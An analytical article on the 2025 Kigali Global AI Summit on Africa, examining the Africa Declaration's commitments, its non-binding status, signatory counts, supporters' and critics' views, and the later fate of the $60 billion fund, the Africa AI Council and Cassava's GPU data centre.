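# The Kigali Global AI Summit on Africa: reception, criticism and results

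## The summit and what it promised

The Global AI Summit on Africa was a meeting of governments, companies, funders and researchers in Kigali, Rwanda, on 3 and 4 April 2025. It ended with the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, a short text in which most African governments set out their plans for skills, data, computing power, investment and regulation. The promises that matter most for later judgments of the summit are a $60 billion Africa AI Fund and a continental advisory body, the Africa AI Council.

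The main organiser was C4IR Rwanda (the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution), a technology-policy centre linked to the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. According to C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025), the centre hosted the event with Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, in collaboration with the Forum. Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African governments on digital policy, had a large part in the outcome, though it was not a host. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs its board.

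Rwanda's ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, announced the summit at Davos in January 2024. It was first planned for October of that year, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). It moved to April 2025, two months after the AI Action Summit in Paris, which was one of a series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Kigali was not part of that series, but the signatories of the Paris statement listed it first among the coming events they looked forward to, according to the French text hosted by the Gendarmerie nationale.

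The organisers chose the theme "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend: Reimagining Economic Opportunities for Africa's Workforce". A demographic dividend is the growth an economy can gain when people of working age make up a large share of the population, if they find work. The World Economic Forum's *Why young people will shape Africa's AI future* (2025) says that by 2035 more young people will join the workforce each year in Africa than in the rest of the world combined. In their programme, the organisers said AI could add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030, lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year. The $2.9 trillion figure is questionable, because *Africa's AI ambitions take the spotlight in Rwanda* (Onukwue, 2025) cites an estimate that AI would raise Africa's annual output by 3%, *to* $2.9 trillion, which would make the gain about $84 billion.

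Attendance figures differ by a factor of two. C4IR Rwanda counted over 2,000 delegates of at least 97 nationalities, including over 1,000 international delegates and over 400 students and young innovators. Most press reports from the time gave about half that total. The Ethiopian News Agency's *Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali* (2025) reported more than 1,000 participants from 95 countries, and Dounia Ben Mohamed, reporting from Kigali, gave over 1,000 from 45 countries (possibly a slip for 95). Onukwue's article suggests one explanation. It was published on 2 April, the day before the summit opened, and already described "more than 1,000" people gathering, so the lower figure was circulating before anyone could have counted. That figure also matches the organisers' count of international delegates, which some reporters may have mistaken for the total. The higher figure seems better for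 total attendance, though it comes from the hosts. The number of nationalities is also a looser measure than the number of countries represented, since a foreigner living in Kigali can add a nationality without representing any government.

### The seven commitments

The Declaration runs to five pages, including the French version, according to *A is for Africa* by the law firm Deneys. *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa* (Timileyin Omilana, 2025) describes it as the work of more than 50 countries, facilitated by Smart Africa, C4IR Rwanda and the Kenyan company Qhala, and supported by the Gates Foundation. The signatories tied it to existing policies, chiefly the African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy. The trade show AI Expo Africa reproduces the English text in *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, crediting C4IR Rwanda.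 The text has seven headings, and none of its promises has a deadline.

On talent, the signatories commit to providing AI education for young people at all levels, new university curricula, stronger PhD programmes in Africa and public training in the benefits and risks of AI. They also "endorse the creation of an African AI Scientific Panel", a group of experts from Africa and the diaspora who would supply policymakers with research on AI's risks and economic effects. However, none of them commits to founding the panel, choosing its members, housing it or paying for it.

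**Data.** The signatories promise a framework for open African data sets and open AI models in fields such as health care, farming, education and climate adaptation, along with common formats, exchange protocols and encryption standards. They also promise to protect consumers and intellectual property, so that African data brings "equitable benefits". These aims are in tension because a foreign company can train its models on an open data set as easily as a local one can. The signatories do not explain how they would keep a share of the value of what they open, and they do not name a body to write the framework.

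**Compute infrastructure.** Compute means the processors that train and run AI models (mainly GPUs), the data centres that house them and the power they draw. The signatories "shall ensure" the deployment of "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" for all regions of the continent. They promise regional data centres on a continental high-speed network, and affordable access for universities, research centres and start-ups. They do not define "sovereign" or give a number of chips, sites or megawatts. The continent has only roughly 15,000 GPUs and less than 2% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

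Five days after Kigali, the European Commission published a much more detailed AI plan. *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law News Update* (2025), from the Centre for International Law (CIL) in Singapore, lists the plan's 13 "AI Factories", larger "Gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips, and €20 billion of investment to mobilise. The comparison is harsh, because the Commission has a budget and a civil service and a gathering of ministers has neither. Still, an outsider could check the European promise against the chips installed in a building, which was not possible with the African one.

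**Market.** The signatories "shall establish" regional hubs for young African AI companies and "shall adopt" an "Africa-first" approach to procurement, which presumably means that public buyers would favour African products. They plan to use the African Continental Free Trade Area to help companies sell across borders. They also want regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out a product under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. They do not say what makes a product African, which is unclear when a local company can build its service on a foreign model.

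**Investment.** The signatories write that a "$60 billion Africa AI Fund will be established", but nobody promises to establish it. Under the other six headings, they make their promises as "we". The money is to come from public, private and philanthropic sources, but the signatories do not give the proportions, and no state commits a sum. They list what the fund should invest in (infrastructure, African companies, training and research) but not who should manage it.

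Reports of the summit often made the $60 billion fund sound more definite than it was. A World Economic Forum article said the fund was "launched" at the event, and African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* referred to a resolution "establishing" it. Crystal Rugege, the head of C4IR Rwanda, was more accurate when she presented the Declaration. In The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*, she spoke of "ambitions to raise" the money. A much smaller agreement at the same summit was firmer because it had a payer, a recipient and a term. The Gates Foundation and Rwanda's government signed a memorandum for an AI Scaling Hub, with $7.5 million over three years.

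**Governance.** The commitments on governance use weaker verbs. The signatories will "support" the adoption of national AI policies in line with the African Union strategy, "support" a platform for sharing knowledge about regulation, and "promote" cooperation, including on cross-border data flows. By Okolo and Raji's count, only about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy in July 2025. A government without one could therefore sign in good faith while still being far from having its own AI rules.

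**Institutional cooperation.** The signatories "endorse the establishment of the Africa AI Council". It is the only new body for which they name a leader, the Smart Africa Steering Committee, which the African Union Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (the United Nations agency for telecoms) co-chair. The council would draw on experts from government, business, civil society and universities. The Declaration gives it no budget, membership list or powers over any state. The idea came more from Smart Africa than from the summit, and Rugege described the clause as support for the alliance's own efforts. The Ethiopian News Agency nevertheless reported in *Global AI Summit on Africa Concludes by Launching Africa's AI Council* (2025) that the summit had launched the council.

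### What the signatures oblige a state to do

The summit's declaration promised very little in law. Whether a declaration is binding depends on whether the parties intended to create legal obligations. The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that governments often choose the word "declaration" deliberately, to state aspirations without taking on duties, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong was a treaty.

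The Africa Declaration appears to be a political commitment rather than a legally binding treaty. To judge whether states intended to be bound, Mathias Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, written for the United Nations' International Law Commission, looks first for an express indication in the text and, where there is none, for other indicators. The Declaration contains no express indication. The signatories do use some treaty-like language, writing "we shall" throughout and closing as ministers and officials "duly authorized" to sign. But the text has no clause on ratification (the step by which a state formally consents to be bound), no date of entry into force and no procedure for disputes, and its promises are so open-ended that a court would struggle to identify a breach.

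So a signatory that builds no data centre and pays nothing into the fund breaks no law, and the other signatories have no legal claim against it. The United Nations thesaurus entry *Declarations* describes such acts as lacking the binding force of a legal norm but expressing "a commitment of will", and the Department of Justice Canada says they may have political or moral force. A minister can cite the Declaration when asking for a budget, and a critic can publicly hold a government to it. Rugege invited such scrutiny when she told delegates that at their next meeting they should be "reporting on progress".

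Governments have reasons to prefer non-binding agreements. The states that commented on Forteau's work noted the growing number of these agreements, and many wanted to keep the flexibility they allow. A treaty with 52 parties and a $60 billion fund would probably have taken years to negotiate and ratify. A non-binding agreement is faster, but its results depend entirely on what each government chooses to do afterwards.

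### Who signed

The document is public, but published counts of its signatories range from 49 states to 55. AI Expo Africa's copy lists 54 signatories: 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa. CIL gives the same breakdown, and Omilana's press release, dated four days after the signing, also gives the total as 54.

Chinasa Okolo, a researcher who attended the summit, gave a lower count of endorsements in *AI is not Africa's savior*, published in August 2025. She counted 49 of the African Union's 55 member states, plus the Union's secretariat and Smart Africa. She and Raji repeated the figure of 49 in January 2026, and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* used it that July. *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund* (Werner, 2025) and *Africa's journey toward ethical AI adoption* (Matata) both reported that all 55 member states endorsed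 the text.

The figure of 55 is the easiest to reject, because three member states are missing from the list: the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara. (The "Republic of the Congo" on the list is the DRC's smaller neighbour.) The gap between 49 and 52 is harder to explain. Okolo and Raji cite C4IR Rwanda for their number, and CIL links to C4IR Rwanda's summit page for its own, so both counts lead back to the same organiser. There may have been more than one version of the list. A firm acting for the Rwanda Development Board filed a copy of the summit page, as it stood on 6 April 2025, with the US Department of Justice. That copy has a link to the full Declaration but doesn't give the number of signatories. For now 52 is the best figure, since it is the only one for which every signatory is named.

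Little can be concluded from the three absences. Rwanda was in open conflict with the Democratic Republic of Congo at the time, but that alone does not establish why Congo's name is missing, and it would not explain Tanzania's absence. The organisers had billed Tanzania's education minister, Adolf Mkenda, among the summit's "thought leaders". A country's presence on the list does not prove that it sent senior officials, either. On the eve of the summit, Onukwue expected cabinet officials from about 20 African countries, fewer than half of the 52 that appear as signatories.

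## Praise for the summit and the charge of hype

The summit's supporters saw getting so many governments to sign one text as an achievement in itself. In Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025), Stephanie Ifayemi wrote that African countries are at very different stages with AI, yet now had "a shared commitment to specific objectives". Her praise came with the condition that civil society organisations, workers and citizens should have a place in carrying out the Declaration. Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups. Ifayemi led a panel on trust and safety at the summit, and the coalition's chief executive spoke at the closing ceremony.

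The common text was less new than this suggests, since Ifayemi herself described the Declaration as pooling parts of existing strategies. The summit's contribution was mostly political, in that governments themselves endorsed the aims and attached a sum of money to them.

The supporters have a better case on the venue. Okolo and Raji welcomed the summit as a shift away from European countries hosting the prominent AI meetings. They argued that fair inclusion means poorer countries help to start such efforts, rather than only being invited to the sidelines or asked to sign what others have drafted. Kigali does well by that demanding standard, since an African minister announced the meeting and African organisations facilitated the text. Bilal Mateen, who attended as chief AI officer of the health organisation PATH, told African Business that the G7 countries can hold only so many summits among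 themselves before someone asks about the rest of the world.

Ministers and officials spoke more bluntly at a closed-circle dialogue that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held at the summit with Smart Africa. *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah, 2025) quotes an unnamed participant as saying, "Africans are done with letting the world dictate the terms".

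The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) was also favourable. Ochieng (2025), in *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*, wrote of the meeting's "powerful vision". However, UNDP was a partner of the host government, and its head in Rwanda told delegates that the agency was helping the country set up an AI authority. Ochieng's colleague Gomera (2025), in *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa*, was also enthusiastic, but he noted that a medium-sized data centre uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes and that the money that trains a group of AI engineers could build schools or train health workers. He concluded that African countries should use AI only on their largest problems, such as food supply and disease. He also quoted Hardy Pemhiwa as saying "we're building our own table". Pemhiwa had a commercial interest in that goal, since he runs Cassava Technologies, which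 had just announced a chain of AI data centres with the chipmaker Nvidia.

Nearly everyone quoted so far had some part in the event. Okolo's praise is the most credible because she is also the summit's most detailed critic.

Other observers were unimpressed from the start and asked on social media and in opinion pieces where the builders, the investors and the outcomes were. Timothy Laku, a chief information officer who leads digital projects across the continent, called these questions fair and answered them in CIO Africa's *Why GAISAfrica2025 Was Africa's AI Inflection Point* (2025). He wrote that the builders were the 400 students and young innovators who attended, and that new hubs would give them computing power and mentors. For investors, he pointed to the proposed $60 billion fund and added that Africa had created large shared financing bodies before, such as the African Development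 Fund. On outcomes, he argued that a summit produces institutions, and that anyone waiting for billion-dollar start-ups "to appear overnight" had missed the point.

Laku is right that nobody could fairly have judged the fund or the council in April 2025. But he listed both among the summit's results, and described "a vision backed by capital" when no state had committed any. The African Development Fund is also an awkward precedent, because it began in 1972 with a signed agreement between the African Development Bank and named donor states. His defence is a reason to wait some years before judging the summit, but the institutions have to exist by then.

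### AI before electricity

A deeper objection is that AI was the wrong place to start. Menzi Ndhlovu, an analyst at the consultancy Signal Risk in Cape Town, told African Business that countries still short of telephone lines and electricity should fix those shortages first. *Africa and the AI race*, an essay by a reporter for Africa Is a Country, a website on African politics and culture, makes this argument most fully.

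The essayist begins with Darlington Akogo, a Ghanaian programmer whose company helps doctors at Accra's main teaching hospital get medical results faster, in a country with one doctor for every 10,000 people. Ghana's regulator has approved his work, yet he relies on foreign funders such as the Gates Foundation. So the continent has talent but lacks the resources to support it. Only 5% of the Africans who could do AI research have the computing power for it. Only 43% of Africans are online, and most of those live in five countries.

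The Central African Republic joined the Kigali pledge with 7.1% of its people online and 14.3% with access to electricity. Its president, Faustin-Archange Touadéra, had already tried to use a new technology to boost growth. He made bitcoin legal tender in 2022, and in February 2025 he launched a memecoin (a cryptocurrency whose value depends mostly on publicity), which soon lost about 95% of its value. The team that assessed the bitcoin plan had proposed improving power and connectivity, but the government apparently did not do so. The essayist takes this as typical of leaders who thought that digitisation, and now AI, would "miraculously boost their economies without structural reforms".

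According to this account, which draws on the economist Angus Deaton, growth requires investment in things such as roads and broadband, investment in people through education, and protection for innovators from expropriation, skewed courts and arbitrary taxes. Its example of what happens without infrastructure is Aliko Dangote, who had to set up his own power supply, a port and a truck factory to build his $20 billion oil refinery in Nigeria. Governments also withhold the infrastructure they have. Fifteen African countries shut down or disrupted the internet in 2024, and Togo, whose president gave a keynote speech in Kigali, has done so during protests.

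Finally, the essayist wrote that only South Africa and Cabo Verde were keeping the pledge African heads of state made in Abuja in 2001 to spend 15% of their budgets on health. Nobody in Kigali had explained where the $60 billion would come from, and the essayist suspected that the funding would end up depending on multinational companies.

Later data strengthen the Abuja parallel. Uzor, Oty and colleagues, in *Analysing government health expenditure in Africa*, found that only South Africa met the target in 2022, while 45 of the 53 countries they studied spent less than 10%. The average share had risen by half a percentage point since 2001. IPS (2025) reported that Rwanda, Botswana and Cabo Verde consistently meet the target, perhaps because Uzor and colleagues counted only money from domestic sources. WHO Africa puts average spending at about half of what the governments promised. The Abuja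 pledge set a percentage that anyone could check against a national budget, but the Kigali signatories accepted no individual targets, so it will be harder to hold any of them responsible for a shortfall.

The Central African Republic is weaker evidence because it is an extreme case. Onukwue's article for Semafor lists it among the three lowest-scoring countries in the world for digital infrastructure, and we can learn little about the other governments that signed from one president's taste for cryptocurrency. The summit also addressed basic infrastructure. In a speech that the essayist quotes, Kagame told delegates to "build a stronger foundation for connectivity". Akogo himself went to Kigali and was pleased with the interest from development funders, though he thought African companies still had work to do to attract venture capital.

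African civil society was divided in much the same way. CIPESA, a digital-policy group in Uganda that contributed to two side sessions at the summit, published *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (*uhuru* is Swahili for freedom). The group credited the summit with acknowledging shortages of power, skills and data centres and with taking "important steps", but wanted governments to provide funds and act on the ideas. The charge that African leaders forgot about infrastructure is therefore wrong, but it is much harder to answer the charge that they had not shown how they would pay for it.

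### The "only way"

Okolo called the summit a significant milestone, but in *AI is not Africa's savior* she criticizes how people there talked about AI. She heard it presented as a remedy for poor governance, corruption, weak infrastructure and even conflict, and calls this technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve problems whose causes are social or political.

Okolo's main example is a report circulated at a session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University. It contained the claim that "AI is the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa". She argues that companies have good reason to promote such claims because African governments are probably the largest potential market for AI on the continent. The sponsors fit her description. Sand Technologies advertises AI for African governments, and its chief executive, Fred Swaniker,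 also founded the African Leadership Group, according to UN Global Compact's *Fred Swaniker*. Okolo published her criticism through the Brookings Institution, which discloses that Google is one of its donors, so her criticism went against the institution's interest.

Taken literally, the "only way" claim is false, because Sub-Saharan Africa has already had a transformation that did not need AI. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the region skipped fixed telephone lines and went straight to mobile networks, which brought isolated informal businesses into larger markets.

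Similar language appeared outside the handout that week. In *Africa's AI moment*, published in African Business, the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, presented AI as an opportunity that "does not depend on external aid, imported technologies or legacy infrastructure". Further down, *Africa's AI moment* calls for data centres and digital identity systems, proposes paying for AI partly with concessional finance (money on softer terms than the market's, often from aid donors), and admits that AI is no silver bullet. These qualifications are sensible, but they contradict the earlier claim.

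In August 2025, Okolo also rejected a forecast she had heard in Kigali that artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, would arrive by the end of that year. She thought AI was "quite far from being generally intelligent" and that building a large language model for every African language was infeasible. AI has advanced greatly since then, so her remarks are a poor guide to what it can do in December 2026.

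Her argument about priorities still holds, because AI's effect on productivity also depends on how widely it is used. Schindler and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate this effect by multiplying three numbers for each sector: the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of firms or workers who use it, and the saving on each task. They then weight the sectors by size and add up the results. Suppose AI can help with a fifth of a sector's tasks and cut the cost of each by a quarter. Productivity rises by 5% if every firm uses it, but by only 0.5% if one in ten does. Better AI increases the share of tasks it can affect and the saving on each, but power cuts, expensive data and a lack of skills limit how many firms and workers use it.

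The team estimates that, under present conditions, AI would raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2% over ten years, against about 1% in Europe, and the region's total output by 0.4%. With faster adoption and better foundations, productivity could rise by 2.1% and output by about 4%. Even the best case is far below the organisers' claim that AI could add $2.9 trillion by 2030, which is about equal to the continent's whole yearly output. CIPESA reported that speakers at an independent webinar on the eve of the summit had already criticised that figure, partly because governments were not investing in the workforce needed to achieve it.

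Schindler and colleagues agree with Okolo on priorities, since they want governments to treat AI as one part of wider structural reform. But they also answer Ndhlovu by arguing that some uses of AI can start before the power stations are finished. Cheap AI advice to farmers, some of it sent by text message, has already produced double-digit gains in yields and incomes.

Okolo has since put her case in terms of long-run cost. *Reframing Impact* (Okolo, 2026) warns that a company may offer a government a low price for the first couple of years, and that the bill may become unaffordable as use grows. However good the model is, the government would then have spent money on a system it can no longer run instead of on pressing social problems.

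### Whether data centres bring power with them

Okolo herself gives the best reply to the critics. She grants that AI research needs electricity, telecoms, cloud computing and educated people, so investment in AI could leave African countries with steadier power and wider internet access even if the AI boom collapses.

Schindler and colleagues explain how this might work. A data centre needs a large, predictable amount of power for many years, and that demand can attract private investment in new generation and a larger grid, which nearby communities can then use. But the data centre may also take electricity from existing users. The outcome depends on the power contract and on whether the government requires the grid to grow. The team calculates that if sub-Saharan Africa had only 0.5% of the world's AI data-centre capacity in 2035, those centres would need about 14 gigawatts, a tenth of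 the region's generating capacity in 2023.

In May 2024 Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya, but the project has since stalled. President William Ruto said it would have needed a third of the country's roughly 3,000 megawatts, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center*. He said that to switch it on, "we would need to shut off power for half the country". Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports instead that the project stalled because the government did not meet Microsoft's demand for guaranteed annual payments. PC Gamer reports that Ruto now uses the project to argue for raising national capacity to 10,000 megawatts by 2030. If Kenya reaches that target, AI will have helped to expand its electricity supply.

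The spillover argument answers part of the criticism. AI can strengthen the case for a power station where a government bargains well. It does much less for primary schools, courts or tax offices, which were a large part of Deaton's list, and it will not stop a government from cutting off the internet during protests. Okolo does not claim otherwise, and she wants governments to pursue basic development whether or not it serves their plans for AI.

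Gomera acknowledged the costs and Okolo acknowledged the milestone, so the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. They still differ over whether the summit would deliver results and whose summit it was. Laku thought it had laid foundations, while the essayist expected another Abuja. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa was still launching a new group to turn AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). On the question of ownership, Pemhiwa spoke of Africans building their own table, while Okolo noted how many of the participants had something to sell.

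## What became of the fund, the council and the other promises

By December 2026, 20 months after the summit, there was still no sign of the $60 billion Africa AI Fund. The Africa AI Council had members and had met, but had apparently published no recommendations. Cassava Technologies, whose founder co-chaired the summit, had about 2,000 Nvidia processors running in Cape Town, but it had promised 3,000 by June 2025. Smart Africa had announced the council before the summit, and Cassava had already announced its processors, so the fund is the best test of what the summit itself achieved.

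### The $60 billion fund

The delegates left Kigali without saying where the money for the fund would come from. In May 2025 an official at Senegal's digital ministry told reporters to expect nothing concrete before the next African Union summit, and complained of a lack of transparency about how the fund would be governed. A Moroccan official was more hopeful because the fund had at least been costed, though the Declaration gives only a total, with no breakdown.

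News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* reported in January 2026 that the fund "remains largely on paper". The signatories had no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable for raising the money. They also had not decided how to divide the cost between governments, development banks and private investors.

The same News Ghana article listed the Democratic Republic of Congo as a signatory, although the country is not on the published list. It also described the council's structure as unclear in mid-January 2026, two months after Smart Africa had named all the members. Neither mistake affects the finding about the fund, which anyone can check against the Declaration. There appears to be no public record of any government, bank or donor paying into the fund since then.

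Most signatories would struggle to pay into the fund. News Ghana cites African Development Bank figures that put average public debt at 66% of GDP in 2024, with more than 20 countries in debt distress or at high risk of it. If the 52 states split the $60 billion evenly, each would owe about $1.15 billion. The Declaration also counts on private and philanthropic money, but even a tenth of the total would cost each state $115 million. Some governments would probably rather spend such sums at home. *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Morocco, which signed the Declaration, plans a $256 million fund for start-ups as part of a push to develop AI domestically.

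Enza Capital, an investment firm in Nairobi, has a private fund with a confusingly similar name, the "AI Africa Fund". It had raised about $21 million by November 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Enza Capital Reaches $21m First Close for AI Africa Fund*). Its target is $60 million, a thousandth of the Kigali figure, and nothing suggests that it is connected with the Declaration.

### Whether other money has taken its place

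Two larger schemes have appeared since. The African Development Bank and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative with partners at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026. In an October press release, UNDP (2026) said the aim was "orchestrating" $1 billion a year over the next decade, which suggests that the two institutions will mostly arrange funding from others. In each country, they plan to identify where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and bring governments and investors together to pay for them. They will begin with five countries and want to reach twenty by the end of 2027. In October they were still inviting governments, development banks, companies and philanthropies to join, so the $10 billion is also a target.

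In November 2026, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed a $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund. *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that it would anchor a wider $50 billion effort. Adesina cannot commit the bank's money.

UNDP did not mention the Kigali fund or the Declaration when it described AI 10 Billion. A supporter could still argue that these schemes carry out the Kigali pledge under other names. The Declaration does not name a manager for the fund or require the money to sit in one account, and AI 10 Billion draws on the same mix of public, private and philanthropic sources. But if every large AI investment in Africa counts towards the $60 billion, the signatories could claim success without doing anything.

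AI 10 Billion looks more like a smaller substitute for the Kigali fund. It is a sixth of the size and spread over ten years, but it has the backing of two established institutions and a procedure for choosing projects. Adesina's proposal is closer to the Kigali fund in size, and would make little sense if that fund were already working.

Private investment alone would be a poor replacement for a continental fund, because so much of it goes to four countries, while a fund could send money to the other fifty. According to News Ghana, Lerato Mataboge, an African Union commissioner, told a meeting in Addis Ababa in December 2025 that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of AI start-up funding in the first quarter of that year.

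The summit's defenders can fairly reply that 20 months is a short time to build a continental fund. Governments announced the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in poorer countries, in Copenhagen in December 2009, and its board did not approve the first projects until November 2015. By that standard, it is too early to expect the Africa AI Fund to have its $60 billion or to be spending it. However, governments formally established the climate fund within a year of Copenhagen, and within 20 months they had a 40-member committee designing it. The Africa AI Fund has no known equivalent, so it is reasonable to ask who is in charge of raising the money.

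### The Africa AI Council

The council has made more progress, though it took longer than planned. Smart Africa announced it in Rabat on 4 February 2025, two months before the summit. *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa's AI Future* (Benamara, 2025) reported that the alliance intended to unveil the 15 members in Kigali. C4IR Rwanda and Qhala, the Kenyan company that later helped with the Declaration, were to help set up a secretariat. Qhala had raised start-up money from the Gates Foundation for work on the council's strategic plan.

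Smart Africa's steering committee endorsed the Africa AI Council at a meeting in Kigali, as CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* reported, and the signatories of the Declaration also endorsed it. But the planned unveiling did not take place there, and nobody named the members. Officials then said they would settle the list in July, and that date also passed without one.

Smart Africa's board finally established the council in November 2025, at the Transform Africa Summit in Conakry, Guinea, according to Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025). *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release in allAfrica, lists the members. Smart Africa, the African Union Commission and the International Telecommunication Union ran the selection after a call for nominations drew more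 than 400 applications.

| Government ministers | Independent members |
|---|---|
| Sid Ali Zerrouki, Algeria | Paulin Basinga, Gates Foundation |
| Boukar Michel, Chad | Karim Beguir, InstaDeep (AI company) |
| William Kabogo, Kenya | Yasser Shaker, Orange Middle East and Africa (telecoms) |
| Bosun Tijani, Nigeria | Chenai Chair, Masakhane African Languages Hub |
| Paula Ingabire, Rwanda | Akua Gyekye, Microsoft |
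| Cina Lawson, Togo | Vukosi Marivate, University of Pretoria |
| Tatenda Mavetera, Zimbabwe | Walid Naffati, Tunisie Haut Débit (media) |
| | Alex Okosi, Google |

The council is an advisory body whose mandate, according to allAfrica, is to provide "strategic, actionable recommendations". Smart Africa's earlier plans were broader. We Are Tech Africa's *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* reported that the council would define common AI frameworks, encourage partnerships between governments and companies, and speed up the building of digital infrastructure. But it has no known power to make a government adopt a framework or pay for a data centre. The seven ministers on the council can take its advice back to their own cabinets, but the other 45 states that signed the Declaration have no minister on it.

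The council's members first met in person in March 2026, on the sidelines of MWC Barcelona, a mobile industry trade fair. Didier Nkurikiyimfura, who heads AI work at Smart Africa, described the results as progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports no specific recommendations.

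Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* proposed that the council convene a temporary working group on AI safety and security, then establish a permanent regional task force. The council's six working groups instead cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, so safety would presumably have to fit under governance.

On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched the AI Leaders Collective to support those six working groups. Officials, researchers and company leaders are to work in short "sprints", each on one question from a group, and share what has failed elsewhere as well as what has worked. This seems more useful than another conference. But Africapreneurs noted that the organisers had not given dates for the first sprints or said how they would choose participants.

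The summit deserves only a little of the credit for the council, which would probably exist without it. Smart Africa had the idea, ran the selection with its partners and founded the council at its own event in another country. The summit gave the project the endorsement of 52 states, including some outside the Smart Africa alliance, which may help when the council eventually makes recommendations.

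### The scientific panel and the scaling hub

It is less clear what happened to the African AI Scientific Panel, which the signatories also endorsed. Smart Africa's announcements about the council and the Collective, as allAfrica and Africapreneurs published them, do not mention it. This is only weak evidence that the panel does not exist, because the signatories did not make Smart Africa or anyone else responsible for it.

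Rwanda's AI Scaling Hub should eventually be easier to assess. The government's three-year agreement with the Gates Foundation runs until about April 2028, so the hub is not late, but it is unclear how much of the money it has spent or which projects it has supported. The summit may have had little to do with the hub, since the two parties could have signed the same agreement without it.

### Cassava's processors

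Cassava made the promise that was easiest to check. On 25 March 2025, nine days before the summit, TechCentral's *Cassava Technologies to build 'AI factory' to serve Africa* reported that the company would install Nvidia computing equipment in South Africa by June, then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. "AI factory" is Nvidia's term for a data centre built for AI work. Hardy Pemhiwa, Cassava's chief executive, told TechCentral that the South African site would have 3,000 GPUs by then. The company planned about 12,000 across the continent over three to four years, at a cost of up to $720 million.

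At the summit, Cassava's founder, Strive Masiyiwa, repeated the plan with slightly different numbers. He said that over 3,000 GPUs would arrive in South Africa the following month and that the company would install 10,000 more across five sites, according to ITWeb Africa's *First AI factory set to transform Africa's digital future* (2025).

There was good reason to welcome this. Lewis explained in *Africa's first 'AI factory' could be a breakthrough for the continent*, published on the summit's opening day, that the most powerful Nvidia GPUs cost as much as $40,000 each and that developers who rent them from foreign cloud companies pay extra to move data between regions. Alex Tsado, whose non-profit Alliance4AI helps African institutions adopt new technology, told Lewis that Masiyiwa had made the first big public commitment of its kind and that it could prompt others to follow. But he wondered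 how Cassava would cope with unreliable power grids.

Cassava missed the June deadline. In November 2025, Masiyiwa said the GPUs had arrived in about 28 containerised shipments but the centre was still under construction, ITWeb reported. Cassava announced the launch on 18 March 2026, according to Onyeagoro (2026), in *Cassava Technologies Launches AI Factory in South Africa, Plans Expansion Across Africa*. But in early May, Ziaad Suleman, who runs the company in South Africa and Botswana, told ITWeb that the site would go live "soon". He said a first deployment was in place and more services would follow over four to six weeks. Cassava may have counted that first deployment as the launch.

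The best independent evidence comes from the June 2026 TOP500 ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which lists the Cape Town machine in 36th place. Many companies do not submit their largest machines, so its true rank is lower. The listing does not give the number of GPUs, but it can be estimated from the 285,696 cores recorded and the GPU model, Nvidia's H200. A server of this type normally holds eight H200s, each counted as 132 cores, and two main processors with 48 cores each. At 1,152 cores per server, the machine would have 248 servers and 1,984 GPUs.

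This closely matches Cassava's own account. In November 2026, Boyd Chislett, the head of its data-centre business, said that the Cape Town site had more than 2,000 GPUs (Bannier, 2026, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). The company had therefore delivered about two-thirds of the promised number, roughly a year late.

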